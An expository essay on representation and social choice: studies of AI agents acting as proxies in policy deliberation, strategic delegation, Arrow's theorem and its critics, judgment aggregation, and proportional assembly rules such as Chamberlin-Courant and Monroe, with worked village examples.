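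*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), unlike these studies, asked people what it was like to have a proxy. The study took place in November 2026 with 746 participants in the United States, who were asked to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety policy. Each participant went through three procedures, on different topics and in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other citizens. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in a similar discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy.

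Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when a proxy spoke for them and 6.1 with the single AI. On this scale, proxies closed 0.8 points of the 1.5-point gap between the single AI and speaking for oneself, or a little over half. The researchers' headline figure is 68%, which matches the results of a separate questionnaire. On fairness, proxies closed 82% of the gap, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

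Most participants thought their agent had represented their opinions accurately, but whether they thought so explained almost none of the remaining gap in satisfaction. People seem to want to take part even when a proxy would say much the same things they would. One participant complained of having "no agency" after the short interview. Others who spoke for themselves found it hard to keep up with the AI agents. Since every other member of these groups was an AI, the experiment can't show how using a proxy compares with attending a meeting of people.

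### Delegates unlike the people who send them

Copying and outcome equivalence both compare a representative with what would have happened if you had gone yourself. People often choose a representative because they hope for something better. Strategic delegation means sending somebody whose preferences differ from yours because that will move the result towards what you want. A trustee also departs from your wishes, but with strategic delegation you choose the departure in advance.

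Klumpp (2006), in *Who Represents Whom*, studies this in a model of a legislature. Each district elects one of its own citizens. Candidates can't make binding promises, so winners follow their own preferences once elected. A randomly chosen legislator proposes a policy, and the assembly votes on whether to adopt it or keep things as they are.

For example, suppose three districts are deciding how much to raise a tax. One elects a legislator who wants a rise of 1 point, another elects one who wants 10, and a voter in the third wants 4. Each legislator votes for any proposal at least as close to his or her ideal as no rise, so one who wants 4 will accept up to 8, and one who wants 2 will accept up to 4. The table shows the resulting rise.

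| Who makes the proposal | If the voter's district sends someone who wants 4 | If it sends someone who wants 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The legislator who wants 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The district's own legislator | 4 | 2 |
| The legislator who wants 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Average distance from the voter's 4 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The voter does better with a delegate who wants only half as much. This delegate proposes too small a rise when he gets the chance, but he also refuses to vote for a very large one, which matters more. If the most ambitious legislator had wanted 5 instead of 10, the voter would have done better with a delegate like herself. Klumpp proves more generally that when districts are similar, each elects its median voter, but when they differ enough, they elect people who are more attached to the status quo than most of their constituents are. If many districts do this, a majority in every district may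 be worse off than under a different legislature. In other models that Klumpp reviews, voters instead elect people who want to spend more than they do.

The delegate who wants 2 fails both tests of representation, because he doesn't behave as the voter would and his results differ from those she would have obtained herself. His results are better for her, but a measure based on the size of the gap counts gains and losses alike. If only losses counted against a representative, the ideal one would be the shrewdest available bargainer, and those who could afford one would gain at other people's expense. In its full form, Jarrett and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it covers the payoffs of everyone in the group, so a proxy who wins you more than you could have won yourself, at the expense of others in the group, is not equivalent to you.

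A person can act strategically by choosing how much to tell their AI proxy. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) analyses two people whose proxies each state a position, and the group adopts the average. A proxy given no information about its user defaults to a typical person's preferences. The more the user reveals, the closer the proxy comes to the user's true position, but revealing more takes time and effort, and revealing everything would take an impossible amount.

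Take a scale of 0 to 100 for how quiet a weekend should be, and let the proxies assume 50 unless told otherwise. Alice wants 80 and Bob wants 30. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the result and what they want. Ignore the cost of disclosure for the moment:

- If Alice says nothing to her proxy, Bob can cut his loss from 400 to 100 by telling his proxy everything, which moves the result from 50 to 40.
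- If Alice tells hers everything, Bob can cut his loss from 1,225 to 625, which moves the result from 65 to 55.

Alice's disclosure doubles what Bob gains by disclosing, from 300 to 600. Now suppose that Bob wants 70 instead of 30. If Alice says nothing, he again gains 300 by full disclosure. If she tells her proxy everything, the result is already 65 and his loss is only 25, so he has little reason to disclose anything. Chen and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. People reveal more when their preferences conflict than when they are on the same side and can rely on each other's disclosures.

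What you tell your proxy therefore depends on whom you expect to face. Chen and colleagues also find that the total loss from unwanted results is never smaller with proxies than when people take part directly, although one person may do better. If Alice tells her proxy everything and the Bob who wants 30 tells his nothing, the result is 65 instead of the 55 they would have reached in person, so Alice gains from Bob's silence. The model covers only two people and one issue, and they can withhold information but not lie.

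The way a proxy argues also seems to matter. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 simulated discussions in which AI agents represented invented people and negotiated a budget. The final budget came closer to a person's wishes when that person's agent was told to write long messages or be less cooperative. Stating the desired numbers also helped, especially when the agent did not exaggerate them. Agents that spoke later had more influence, as did agents running on certain language models.

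Anyone who knows this has a reason to send a proxy that is wordier and more stubborn than they are. The advantage might shrink if everyone did so, but until then, people who were slow to learn the tactic or had a weaker model would lose out. In the experiment with human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

### Predicting a view and having authority to voice it

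A pollster who could predict your vote without error would still have no right to cast it. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, list authorisation as one of six things that democracy is good for. On their account, people may exercise power on our behalf because we control them through a procedure in which everyone has an equal say. Even a proxy that copied you perfectly would not gain that authority from its accuracy alone.

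Their explicit objections to AI proxies, though, mostly rest on other items in the list. They doubt that the losing side would have good reason to accept a decision reached by proxies. They point out that nobody develops civic virtue by handing politics to a machine. They complain that proxies treat preferences as fixed, when democratic argument is supposed to change them. James Fazy made much the same objection to Considerant in 1847, arguing that opinions take shape only in debate.

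The first objection seems the weakest. It carries over from their criticism of language models that merge opinions into a single statement by a process nobody can inspect. If proxies cast votes and officials count them, the losers can still check the count, but they can't easily check whether the winners' proxies voted as the winners would have.

Defenders of proxies reply that most people would otherwise not participate at all. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI agents could take part in lawmaking for people who lack the capacity to follow it themselves. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) supports the case for proxies with a study of repeated votes under rules that compensate people who have lost before. Such rules work badly when people miss rounds. Proxies trained on the absentees' past votes restored their influence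 and rarely produced an outcome that would not otherwise have won. But past votes don't show what the absentees would have thought after hearing the arguments.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that AI should make it easier for people to deliberate themselves, rather than replace their choice with a machine's judgement. This fits the finding that people prefer speaking for themselves even to using a proxy they consider accurate. The approach does less for people who will not take part however easy it is.

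Lazar and Manuali concede that a proxy need not treat its user's preferences as fixed, since it could consult the user repeatedly. They think the deeper loss is the experience of meeting an opponent and making concessions. Anthis and colleagues found that participants shifted an average of 13.9 percentage points of their preferred budgets after a proxy spoke for them, compared with 15.4 after they spoke for themselves. So participants' opinions still changed when they used a proxy. Some of this change may be chance, since people often give different answers when asked the same question twice, and none of it came from facing another person.

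Lazar and Manuali also admit that elected politicians often represent their voters badly and that a well-made proxy could follow a person's preferences more faithfully. They think the experiment is worth running, although they consider AI representatives a bad idea on first principles.

The obvious answer to the problem of authority is for people to give their proxies permission. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that works this way. Each user sets up an agent, which interviews them, keeps notes on their views and then joins online discussions on its own initiative. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points out the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. In Pitkin's terms, the website offers authorisation at the start and something like accountability afterwards.

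Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. Other evidence from the site suggests that many users weren't checking what their agents wrote, though the agents may also have been right most of the time. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, against 0.649 after an interview, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, though only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

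A general permission to speak therefore covered many statements that the user had never considered and that may have reflected the language model more than the user. The same is true to some degree of a friend with a blank proxy form, but she votes on behalf of a few people at a few meetings, and can call you if something unexpected is on the agenda. An AI proxy could also ask the user before each decision, as in the topic interviews. Its statements would then have better authority, but asking would take up some of the time that the proxy was meant to save.

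## Whether a group has a preference that can be represented

A proxy can represent one person's preferences accurately or inaccurately because the person has those preferences either way. A councillor who says that the village prefers the park makes the same kind of claim about a hundred people, but it is less clear what could make it true. The claim may describe a fact about the village, or it may only report the result of a counting rule. If it only reports a result, a different rule could have produced a different "preference", as plurality and Borda's method did with the hundred villagers earlier. Arrow's term "social preference" doesn't settle which of these it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, it is partly a term of art, which is compatible with the idea that groups have beliefs and desires of their own but does not require it.

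Whether a group has a preference matters for Arrow's theorem because the theorem's social ordering condition requires the group to have a complete and transitive ranking. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A seems confused, but soon after the theorem appeared, two economists denied that the same pattern is a defect in a group.

### Little and the outvoted villager

The Oxford economist I. M. D. Little argues in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1952), a review of Arrow's book of the same title, that Arrow described a decision process and wrongly called it a social welfare function. In Little's view, calling one state of society better than another is a value judgement, and every value judgement is made by some person. A voting rule arbitrates between many people's value judgements and produces a decision, which need not match anyone's judgement of what is best. An outvoted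 villager can therefore accept that the village will build the park and still think the library would be better for it. If the vote had established what was best for the village, she would have to change her mind or reject the vote.

Little also rejected any link between the rankings for different profiles. If people's tastes change, he argued, we should expect a new ranking of social states, but it need not be related to the old one in any particular way. The independence condition requires such a relation, because it fixes the village's ranking of library and park as long as nobody changes their mind about those two. An observer judging what is good for the village can start afresh whenever the villagers' tastes change, but a village adopts a voting rule before it knows what people will want and then uses it every year. So if Little is right that Arrow was describing a decision process,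 Arrow has more reason to compare profiles.

In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow conceded that his subject was a decision process and not any individual's judgement of welfare, but he argued that such a process was "a proper explication for the intuitive idea of social welfare". Saito quotes the passage in *Arrow's Social Ordering as Moral Obligation*. Arrow took from the philosopher Karl Popper the idea that metaphysical doctrines are often methodological rules that people have mistaken for things. On this view, no social good exists apart from the procedure, and asking what is good for society means asking how a society should settle such questions. Saito thinks Arrow ended up treating the social ranking as a moral rule that lets people with different preferences live together.

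That may satisfy someone who already accepts the procedure, but it does little for the outvoted villager, who wants to know why losing a vote should bear on what is good for the village. Abram Bergson, the economist who introduced social welfare functions in 1938, made a similar point in 1954 when he asked who could tell the citizens that Arrow's ranking expressed their own values.

### Buchanan's defence of going round in circles

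James Buchanan, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of politics, attacked the demand for a group ranking itself. The argument of Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, has four steps:

- Only something with ends of its own can be rational or irrational in pursuing them.
- Individuals have ends, and a group has none apart from those of its members.
- A cycle would show confusion in one person, but in a group it shows only that different people make up different majorities.
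- Cycles are even useful, because they stop any one majority from imposing its choice for good.

The first two steps express what Buchanan called the philosophy of individualism, which "presumes no social utility" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). He and Richard Wagner later explained the third step in their 1977 book on government deficits. A politician needs majority support on each issue but can get it from different people each time, so they saw no reason to expect the consistency of a single person from such a politician (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2020). Bergson also made the argument in the fourth step. He admitted that government by cycle might seem to go round in circles, but thought that a minority afraid of exploitation would not mind, since today's losers could be in tomorrow's majority.

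Arrow answered in 1963 that he required transitivity because it guarantees that the final choice doesn't depend on the path a group takes to reach it, not because he had simply transferred a virtue of persons to society. Without it, the result may depend on who arranges the votes, or the status quo may survive because people cannot agree on a replacement, even though few want to keep it.

The harm can fall on individuals, so someone who shares Buchanan's individualism can't dismiss it, as a small example shows. Three villagers can build a library, a park or a car park, and two builders have bid for the car park, one at a low price and one at a high price.

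| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | library | park | cheap car park |
| Second | park | cheap car park | dear car park |
| Third | cheap car park | dear car park | library |
| Fourth | dear car park | library | park |

The three villagers vote in stages. The park beats the cheap car park, the library beats the park, and the expensive car park beats the library, each time by two votes to one. The village ends up with the expensive car park, although all three would rather have the cheap one. They can object to this outcome without assuming that the village has a mind.

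Buchanan could reply that a fourth vote would unanimously replace the expensive car park with the cheap one. But the park would then beat the cheap car park, and the sequence could begin again. His defence suits decisions that a group can easily reverse, such as next year's football evenings, but it is weak for a building, which is hard to undo.

### Interests and judgements

How much a cycle matters also depends on what people's rankings are about. In a 1977 article, Amartya Sen distinguished two exercises that Arrow's framework treats alike. In one, the rankings express people's own interests, and the aim is to work out what would be best overall given how everyone would fare. In the other, they express people's judgements about what is best for the group, and the aim is to combine those judgements.

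Sen illustrates the first exercise with the division of a cake among people who each want the largest slice. Suppose three people share £90 equally. The first two can outvote the third and move to £40, £40 and £10. The first and third can then move to £50, £0 and £40, after which the second and third can move to £0, £45 and £45. Some pair can always gain at the expense of the person left out, so every division loses a majority vote to another.

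A bigger problem than the cycle is that rankings don't show how one person's gains and losses compare with another's. Taking money from the poorest person and giving it to the other two wins by two votes to one, just as taking it from the richest does, and nothing in the rankings distinguishes the two cases. From the 1930s on, most economists rejected comparisons of gains and losses between people as unscientific, and Sen (1999) observes in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that this left welfare economics with much the same information as a vote count. Little's objection is therefore strongest when rankings express interests, because a vote without those comparisons is poor evidence of who is better off. If the comparisons can be made, there may be a true answer to what is best for the village overall, but it would be a fact about the villagers' lives, whatever the village as a body thinks.

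When rankings express judgements, there is less reason to give extra weight to people who stand to gain more, and counting views looks more appropriate. The reason for wanting consistency is also clearer, because a panel that ranks three bridge designs by safety claims that its ranking is correct, and a cyclical ranking cannot be. Most political votes mix judgements with personal interests. One villager may vote for a park because she wants to walk there, and another because it would benefit poorer children. Their ballots would be identical, so a councillor who wanted to speak for them would have to ask their reasons.

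### When a group needs only a choice

If the village gives up on ranking and asks only for an outcome, the condition of social ordering no longer applies, and the others become conditions on what the village chooses. It must reach a choice whatever its members prefer, it must not choose an alternative when everyone prefers another that is available, its choice from a list must depend only on preferences among the items on it, and no one person may dictate the choice. Plurality rule with a coin toss for ties meets all of these conditions if the village holds a fresh vote for each list.

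Under plurality rule, removing a losing option from the list can change the winner. The village of a hundred chose the library this way. If the owner of the plot rules out the car park, its 33 supporters turn to the park, which then beats the library by 66 to 34. Whoever draws up the list can therefore change the winner without tampering with any ballots.

One remedy is to require less consistency than Arrow did. Sen noticed around 1970 that a group can always find an unbeaten alternative on any list if its strict preferences are transitive, even when its ties are not. One rule that meets this weaker requirement and all Arrow's other conditions ranks one alternative above another only when everybody prefers it, and otherwise declares a tie. Under this rule, any member of the group can block any change. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that every rule of this sort has an oligarchy, a set of people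 who get their way whenever they agree, and any one of whom can stop the group from ranking two alternatives the opposite way to their own ranking. A small oligarchy therefore gives a few people control over the group, while one that includes everyone leaves the group unable to make a change whenever anyone objects.

Asking only that strict preferences never form a cycle helps a little more. With three alternatives, a village can avoid cycles by requiring more than two-thirds of the votes before it counts one alternative as better than another. Suppose 99 villagers split equally between the three rankings that produce the majority cycle. Each alternative then gets 66 votes against the next, exactly two-thirds, so there is neither a cycle nor a winner. John Ferejohn and David Grether showed in 1974 that with *k* alternatives the required share must exceed (*k* − 1)/*k*, so 99 villagers choosing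 among 99 designs for the plot would need all 99 votes, and everyone would have a veto again. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1972 that, in all but the smallest groups, someone also has a veto under any cycle-free rule that meets Arrow's other conditions and lets a single voter's change of mind break a tie.

Vetoes favour whatever exists already. A villager who likes the empty plot as it is gains most from a rule that requires near-unanimity, even though the rule treats every voter alike. Sen reports that an impossibility exactly like Arrow's holds even without any demand for consistency between choices, when the remaining conditions directly restrict what a group may choose. So Buchanan was right that a group need not have a ranking as a person does, but a group without one must accept either vetoes or a result that depends on the list of options and the order of votes.

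### Riker and the will of the people

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued that these results discredit "populism", his term for the view that elections reveal what the people want and that governments should therefore do it. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, finds two arguments in Riker. One is that Arrow's theorem shows there is no general will to reveal. The other is that even under an agreed voting method, people may vote strategically, so the result may not reflect what they truly want. Riker added that the same preferences can yield different winners under different methods, none of which is uniquely fair, and that anyone who controls the agenda can exploit a cycle. Outsiders see only votes, so they can't tell which results came about this way. Riker concluded that voting still lets people throw officials out, and that nobody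 should ask more of it.

If Riker is right, a representative of the people can represent only the wishes of individuals. Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn argued in 1986 that someone can believe in a popular will without defining it as whatever the count produces. She may hold that some policies really do serve the common good and that votes are fallible evidence of which ones. A cycle is then conflicting evidence, which doesn't make votes worthless as evidence in other cases. Coleman and Ferejohn also argued that Riker's claim undermines his own theory. If election results are arbitrary, so is the removal of officials, and the threat of removal gives officials no reason to behave well if it has nothing to do with their conduct.

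Their first reply fits what Sen calls judgements much better than what he calls interests, since a person who votes to get the largest slice of cake gives no evidence about the common good.

The other main reply is empirical. Mackie (2003), in *Democracy Defended*, argues that cycles, strategic voting and control of the agenda are not frequent, harmful or incurable enough to matter. He re-examines every serious historical case of a cycle in the literature, including Riker's claim that one helped to bring about the American Civil War. A chapter called *More of Riker's cycles debunked* covers another that Riker thought he had found in the convention that drafted the US Constitution. Such cases usually rest on inference, because a legislature votes on only a few pairs of alternatives and the historian has to guess how its members would have voted on the rest.

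Counts of elections mostly support Mackie. Adrian van Deemen's 2014 review of published studies found 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%. The true rate is probably lower, since elections with cycles are more likely to be studied. Of nearly two hundred ranked-ballot elections in the United States between 2004 and 2022, only about two had cycles, including one for a Minneapolis council seat. If every ranking were equally likely, a large electorate would have a cycle about 9% of the time with three candidates and 25% of the time with five.

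Cycles are unlikely in elections for a single office, though, because candidates are few and voters often sort them from left to right, which makes preferences close to single-peaked. A legislature dividing a budget is closer to Sen's cake, where cycles are certain if members care only about their own districts. The rarity of cycles also doesn't weaken Riker's complaint about voting methods. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014), in *Empirical social choice*, treats the dependence of results on the voting method as separate from majority cycles. The village of a hundred has no cycle, since the park beats both other alternatives, but plurality rule still picks the library.

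*Can Populism Be Defended?* finds Mackie's empirical case against Riker powerful but his theoretical case less convincing. That seems fair, since someone who replies that cycles are rare still accepts that, where they do occur, the people as a body have no definite preference. A delegate told to vote as most of her constituents wish can usually do so when they face only two alternatives or differ along a single dimension. If her constituents are the three people in the cycle, two of them will prefer another alternative to whichever one she backs.

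### Three judges and a contract

Majorities cannot cycle over a single yes-or-no question, but a group that votes on several connected questions one at a time can still reach inconsistent answers. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) uses a case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

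| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly. But if the court adopted the majority's view on every question, it would hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he is not liable. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The court can vote on the conclusion and find him not liable, but then no set of reasons for the verdict has majority support. Or it can vote on the two premises and find him liable, against the opinion of two of the three judges. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, points out that the usual theory of preferences can't explain the problem.

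Other voting rules have the same problem. List and Pettit show that it affects any rule that treats all members alike, treats all propositions alike, and works for any combination of views as long as each member's own views are complete and logical. Suppose two judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that there was not both. The three propositions have equal support, so the rule must accept all of them or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the court rejects all three, it must hold that there was both a contract and a breach, because it has to take a side on every question, and this contradicts its rejection of the claim that there was a contract. List and Pettit extend the proof to any group of two or more.

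A group can avoid inconsistent judgments by giving something up. If its members can be ordered from left to right so that on each question the yeses are all on one side, majority voting gives consistent results with an odd number of members, and the group adopts the views of the person in the middle. The group can also let a chair decide when the majority votes conflict. It can vote on the premises first and accept whatever follows, although members may disagree about which propositions are the premises. Or it can endorse only propositions that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members support, where *k* is the number of propositions, much like the threshold that prevents cycles. The three judges would then have to be unanimous to endorse a proposition, and they don't all agree on any of them.

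Buchanan might ask why a group should be consistent. List and Pettit answer that many groups have to justify themselves to others or build on what they have already said. They imagine a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. A majority may oppose those cuts, but if the party follows the majority all three times, its programme will be inconsistent, and voters can hold that against it. Pettit has argued elsewhere that a group that keeps its positions consistent, even when a majority disagrees, has in a sense a mind of its own. A follower of Buchanan could accept that groups behave this way and still say that this is only individuals keeping to a procedure they have chosen. On either view, the group's position is no longer a summary of what most members think on each point.

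Majority views on the premises can support a conclusion that every member of the group rejects. In another of List and Pettit's cases, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different one of the three, so each premise has majority support, but nobody wants the guard. A spokesperson who reported the majority's view on each premise would lead listeners to think that the workers wanted to buy it. If the spokesperson instead reported that they had all voted against it, he or she could not give a reason that most of them accept.

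## Choosing an assembly so that every voter has a representative

An assembly can represent voters even if the electorate has no preference of its own, provided that each voter has a member who speaks for her. Chamberlin and Courant (1983), in *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions*, turned this idea into a voting rule. They thought that social choice theorists had almost ignored representation. They started from a question that Gilpin had asked in *On the Representation of Minorities of Electors to Act with the Majority* (1844), which was whether an assembly could represent a community's various interests in its deliberations and still leave the majority in control of its decisions. Gilpin, a paper manufacturer in Philadelphia, had seen one party win all twenty seats on the city's councils in 1841 with 5,545 votes to 4,759. If 394 of its voters had changed sides, the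 party would have lost every seat.

### One member for each voter

Chamberlin and Courant took direct democracy as their ideal. At a well-run village meeting, anyone may speak, but people whose view has already been voiced stay quiet until the vote. One speaker can present a view that three hundred people hold, but the vote must count all three hundred. An assembly that imitates the meeting therefore needs a wide range of views in its debates, and its votes must reflect how many people hold each view. Chamberlin and Courant used one rule to select the members and another to weight their votes.

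Hinz (2022), in *Proportional representation*, a philosophy thesis from Rotterdam, argues that it is not enough for an assembly to cast the right votes. If citizens are sovereign, they should be present at every stage of a decision, in person or through someone else. Members also learn from debate before they vote, so a member who agrees with you at first may later change their mind.

Kacprzyk and Nurmi (2006), in *Political representation: perspectives from fuzzy systems theory*, list the conditions that Chamberlin and Courant laid down. A member represents a voter to the extent that the member

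- expresses the voter's opinions in the assembly's debates,
- responds to other people's arguments as the voter would, and
- votes as the voter would have voted if present.

The second condition partly answers Fazy's objection to Considerant, since a good representative would change her mind when you would have changed yours. But as Kacprzyk and Nurmi point out, nobody can tell how well a member has met the conditions until the assembly's term is over, so voters have to guess. They express their guesses by ranking the candidates.

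Chamberlin and Courant asked how well each voter's own representative represents her, and ignored how she feels about the other members. Her representative is whichever member she ranks highest, so she counts as perfectly represented if her favourite candidate wins a seat, whether the other members are allies or opponents. They didn't ask voters to rank whole assemblies, because a majority could then pick an assembly full of its own favourites and the minority would again have nobody. Ignoring the other members is reasonable when the assembly debates, since one good advocate may be enough, but much less so when it votes.

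### The smallest total

The misrepresentation score measures how far down a voter's ranking her representative stands. It is 0 if the representative is her first choice, 1 if her second, 2 if her third, and so on. Chamberlin and Courant's rule adds up all voters' scores for each possible assembly and selects the assembly with the smallest total. *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (2026) instead adds up the Borda points that voters give their representatives and selects the assembly with the largest total, which is equivalent.

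Suppose 100 villagers elect a council of two from four candidates. Sixty of them rank the candidates a, b, c, d, and the other forty rank them d, c, b, a. With three Borda points for a first place, two for a second, one for a third and none for a fourth, the candidates score as follows:

- a: 60 × 3 + 40 × 0 = 180
- b: 60 × 2 + 40 × 1 = 160
- c: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140
- d: 60 × 0 + 40 × 3 = 120

If the two highest scorers take the seats, the council is a and b. The sixty get their two favourites and the forty get the two candidates they like least. Misrepresentation scores lead to a different council.

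| Council | The sixty | The forty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 60 × 0 = 0 | 40 × 2 = 80 | 80 |
| a and c | 60 × 0 = 0 | 40 × 1 = 40 | 40 |
| a and d | 60 × 0 = 0 | 40 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| b and c | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 1 = 40 | 100 |
| b and d | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 0 = 0 | 60 |
| c and d | 60 × 2 = 120 | 40 × 0 = 0 | 120 |

The rule elects a and d, so every villager has her first choice on the council. Chamberlin and Courant also interpreted the totals as counts of objections. A voter has one objection to a council for each candidate outside it whom she prefers to everyone on it. Each of the forty prefers both c and d to a and b, so the council of a and b has 80 objections in all, and the council of a and d has none.

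If a and d had one vote each, the 60 voters represented by a would have no more say than the 40 represented by d. Chamberlin and Courant therefore give each member one vote for each voter he or she represents. Member a then has 60 votes to d's 40 and wins whenever the two disagree. Naville wanted this division of rights, in which everyone is heard and the majority decides.

But on the council, a casts all sixty of the majority's votes the same way. At a meeting of all the villagers, d's supporters would need to win over eleven of the sixty to carry a vote, whereas on the council they need to win over a. The minority may therefore have more influence than it would at the meeting if a is open-minded, or none if a is not.

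### Equal constituencies and equal votes

Monroe (1995), in *Fully Proportional Representation*, also wanted to use voters' full rankings, since existing electoral systems rely mostly or entirely on first choices. However, according to *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation* (Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann, 2013), he insisted that each member of the assembly should have one vote. To justify this, he required every member to represent the same number of voters, give or take one. Voters who share a representative need not live near one another.

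In the village, each of the two members must then represent 50 people. Whichever two candidates are elected, the assignment that best fits voters' preferences gives 50 of the 60 the member they prefer and assigns the other 10 to the same member as the 40.

| Council | Fifty of the sixty | The other ten | The forty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 50 × 0 = 0 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 40 × 2 = 80 | 90 |
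| a and c | 50 × 0 = 0 | 10 × 2 = 20 | 40 × 1 = 40 | 60 |
| a and d | 50 × 0 = 0 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 40 × 0 = 0 | 30 |
| b and c | 50 × 1 = 50 | 10 × 2 = 20 | 40 × 1 = 40 | 110 |
| b and d | 50 × 1 = 50 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 40 × 0 = 0 | 80 |
| c and d | 50 × 2 = 100 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 40 × 0 = 0 | 130 |

Monroe's rule also elects a and d, but each has one vote, so they tie whenever they disagree, and the forty can block anything the sixty want. Ten of the sixty have a representative whom they ranked last, and the rule doesn't determine which ten, since all sixty have the same ranking.

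The gap between numbers and votes can be much wider than this. Hinz tests Chamberlin and Courant's rule on an example with two seats, in which 220 voters rank three candidates a, b, c and 780 rank them b, c, a. The rule elects a and b with a total of 0, and b outvotes a by 780 to 220. A rule that shared out seats by the size of each group would probably give the 780 both seats, so the smaller group gains a representative that its size might not justify. Monroe's rule also elects a and b. It has to assign 280 of the larger group to a, their last choice, for a total of 560. Electing b and c would be worse, because 500 of the larger group would get their second choice, c, and the 220 would get theirs, b, for a total of 720. Under Monroe's rule a and b have one vote each, so 22% of the voters can block the other 78%.

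Larger councils reduce the problem. If the hundred villagers elected five members and each side had enough candidates, the council would split three to two, as in the bypass example, and the majority would keep control without any weights.

Monroe had reasons to avoid weights. Betzler and colleagues explain that weights proportional to the number of voters represented tend to give too much power to the voters behind the largest blocks, and that people can disagree endlessly about which weights would be right. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes an assembly of six in which one member can never lose a vote, because that member has as many votes as the other five together. A small weight can also understate a member's power. If three members have 45, 45 and 10 votes, any two form a majority, so the member with 10 votes has as much power as the others. Kacprzyk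 and Nurmi therefore call vote shares a notoriously poor guide to influence.

Betzler and colleagues also study versions of both rules that judge a council by its worst-represented voter instead of by the total score. Under Monroe's equal constituencies, these versions are not always better for minorities. In the village, any council that includes d leaves ten of the sixty majority voters with their last choice, a score of 3. The other three councils tie for first place because they leave nobody with a score above 2. The rule therefore excludes d, the first choice of forty people, to spare those ten voters.

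Both original rules give each voter a member to hold to account, as a single-member district does, without leaving out those who voted for losing candidates. *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* (2013) describes this as a great attraction but calls the rules impractical because the best assembly is hard to compute. With forty candidates for ten seats, there are 847,660,528 possible assemblies, and no known method always finds the best one quickly. Betzler and colleagues show that when preferences are single-peaked, a computer can find Chamberlin and Courant's assembly efficiently, but Monroe's original rule remains hard to compute.

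Voters also face a burden, since they have to rank every candidate. Chamberlin and Courant suggested that voters could rank parties instead. Monroe conceded that his pure scheme would have undesirable features with real voters, and proposed modified versions.

### Choosing members to suit the decisions they will make

Chamberlin and Courant started with a definition of good representation and designed an assembly to provide it. Skowron (2016), in *What Do We Elect Committees For?*, starts instead with the decisions an assembly makes. In his model, voters elect an assembly, which then votes yes or no on a series of issues. Each voter cares only about getting the decisions she wants on the issues that matter to her. The best assembly gives voters the most of these decisions in total, and which assembly is best depends on how its members vote.

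To apply Skowron's simplest case to the village, suppose each villager cares about a single proposal. On that proposal, each of the sixty agrees with a and b and disagrees with c and d, while each of the forty agrees with c and d and disagrees with a and b. The table shows how many villagers get the decision they want.

| How the council decides | Council of a and b | Council of a and d |
|---|---|---|
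| One member, drawn by lot, decides | 60 | 50 on average |
| Both must agree to a proposal, and villagers want theirs stopped | 60 | 100 |
| Both must agree to a proposal, and villagers want theirs passed | 60 | 0 |

Under the lottery, a voter's chance of success is the share of members who agree with her. Skowron proves that the best assembly then consists of the candidates with whom the most voters agree, here a and b. When every member has a veto and voters mainly want to block proposals, a voter needs only one member on her side. The best rule is then a version of Chamberlin and Courant's in which a voter's score is 0 if she approves of her representative and 1 if she doesn't. When voters want proposals passed under the same veto, one opponent can block them, so it is better to choose members who all agree with as many voters as possible.

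When an assembly with an odd number of members votes by majority, a voter needs more than half of them on her side, so the best assembly is the one that gives this to as many voters as possible. With three seats, a, b and d would satisfy the sixty just as well as a, b and c. Under simple majority, d's supporters can therefore have their first choice on the council without worsening anyone else's results, but their own results don't improve.

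These proofs suggest that Chamberlin and Courant's selection method suits a jury that must be unanimous better than a parliament. They don't cover the full proposal, though, because members in Skowron's model have one vote each. His proofs for this case also assume that voters know exactly where each candidate stands on the one issue they care about.

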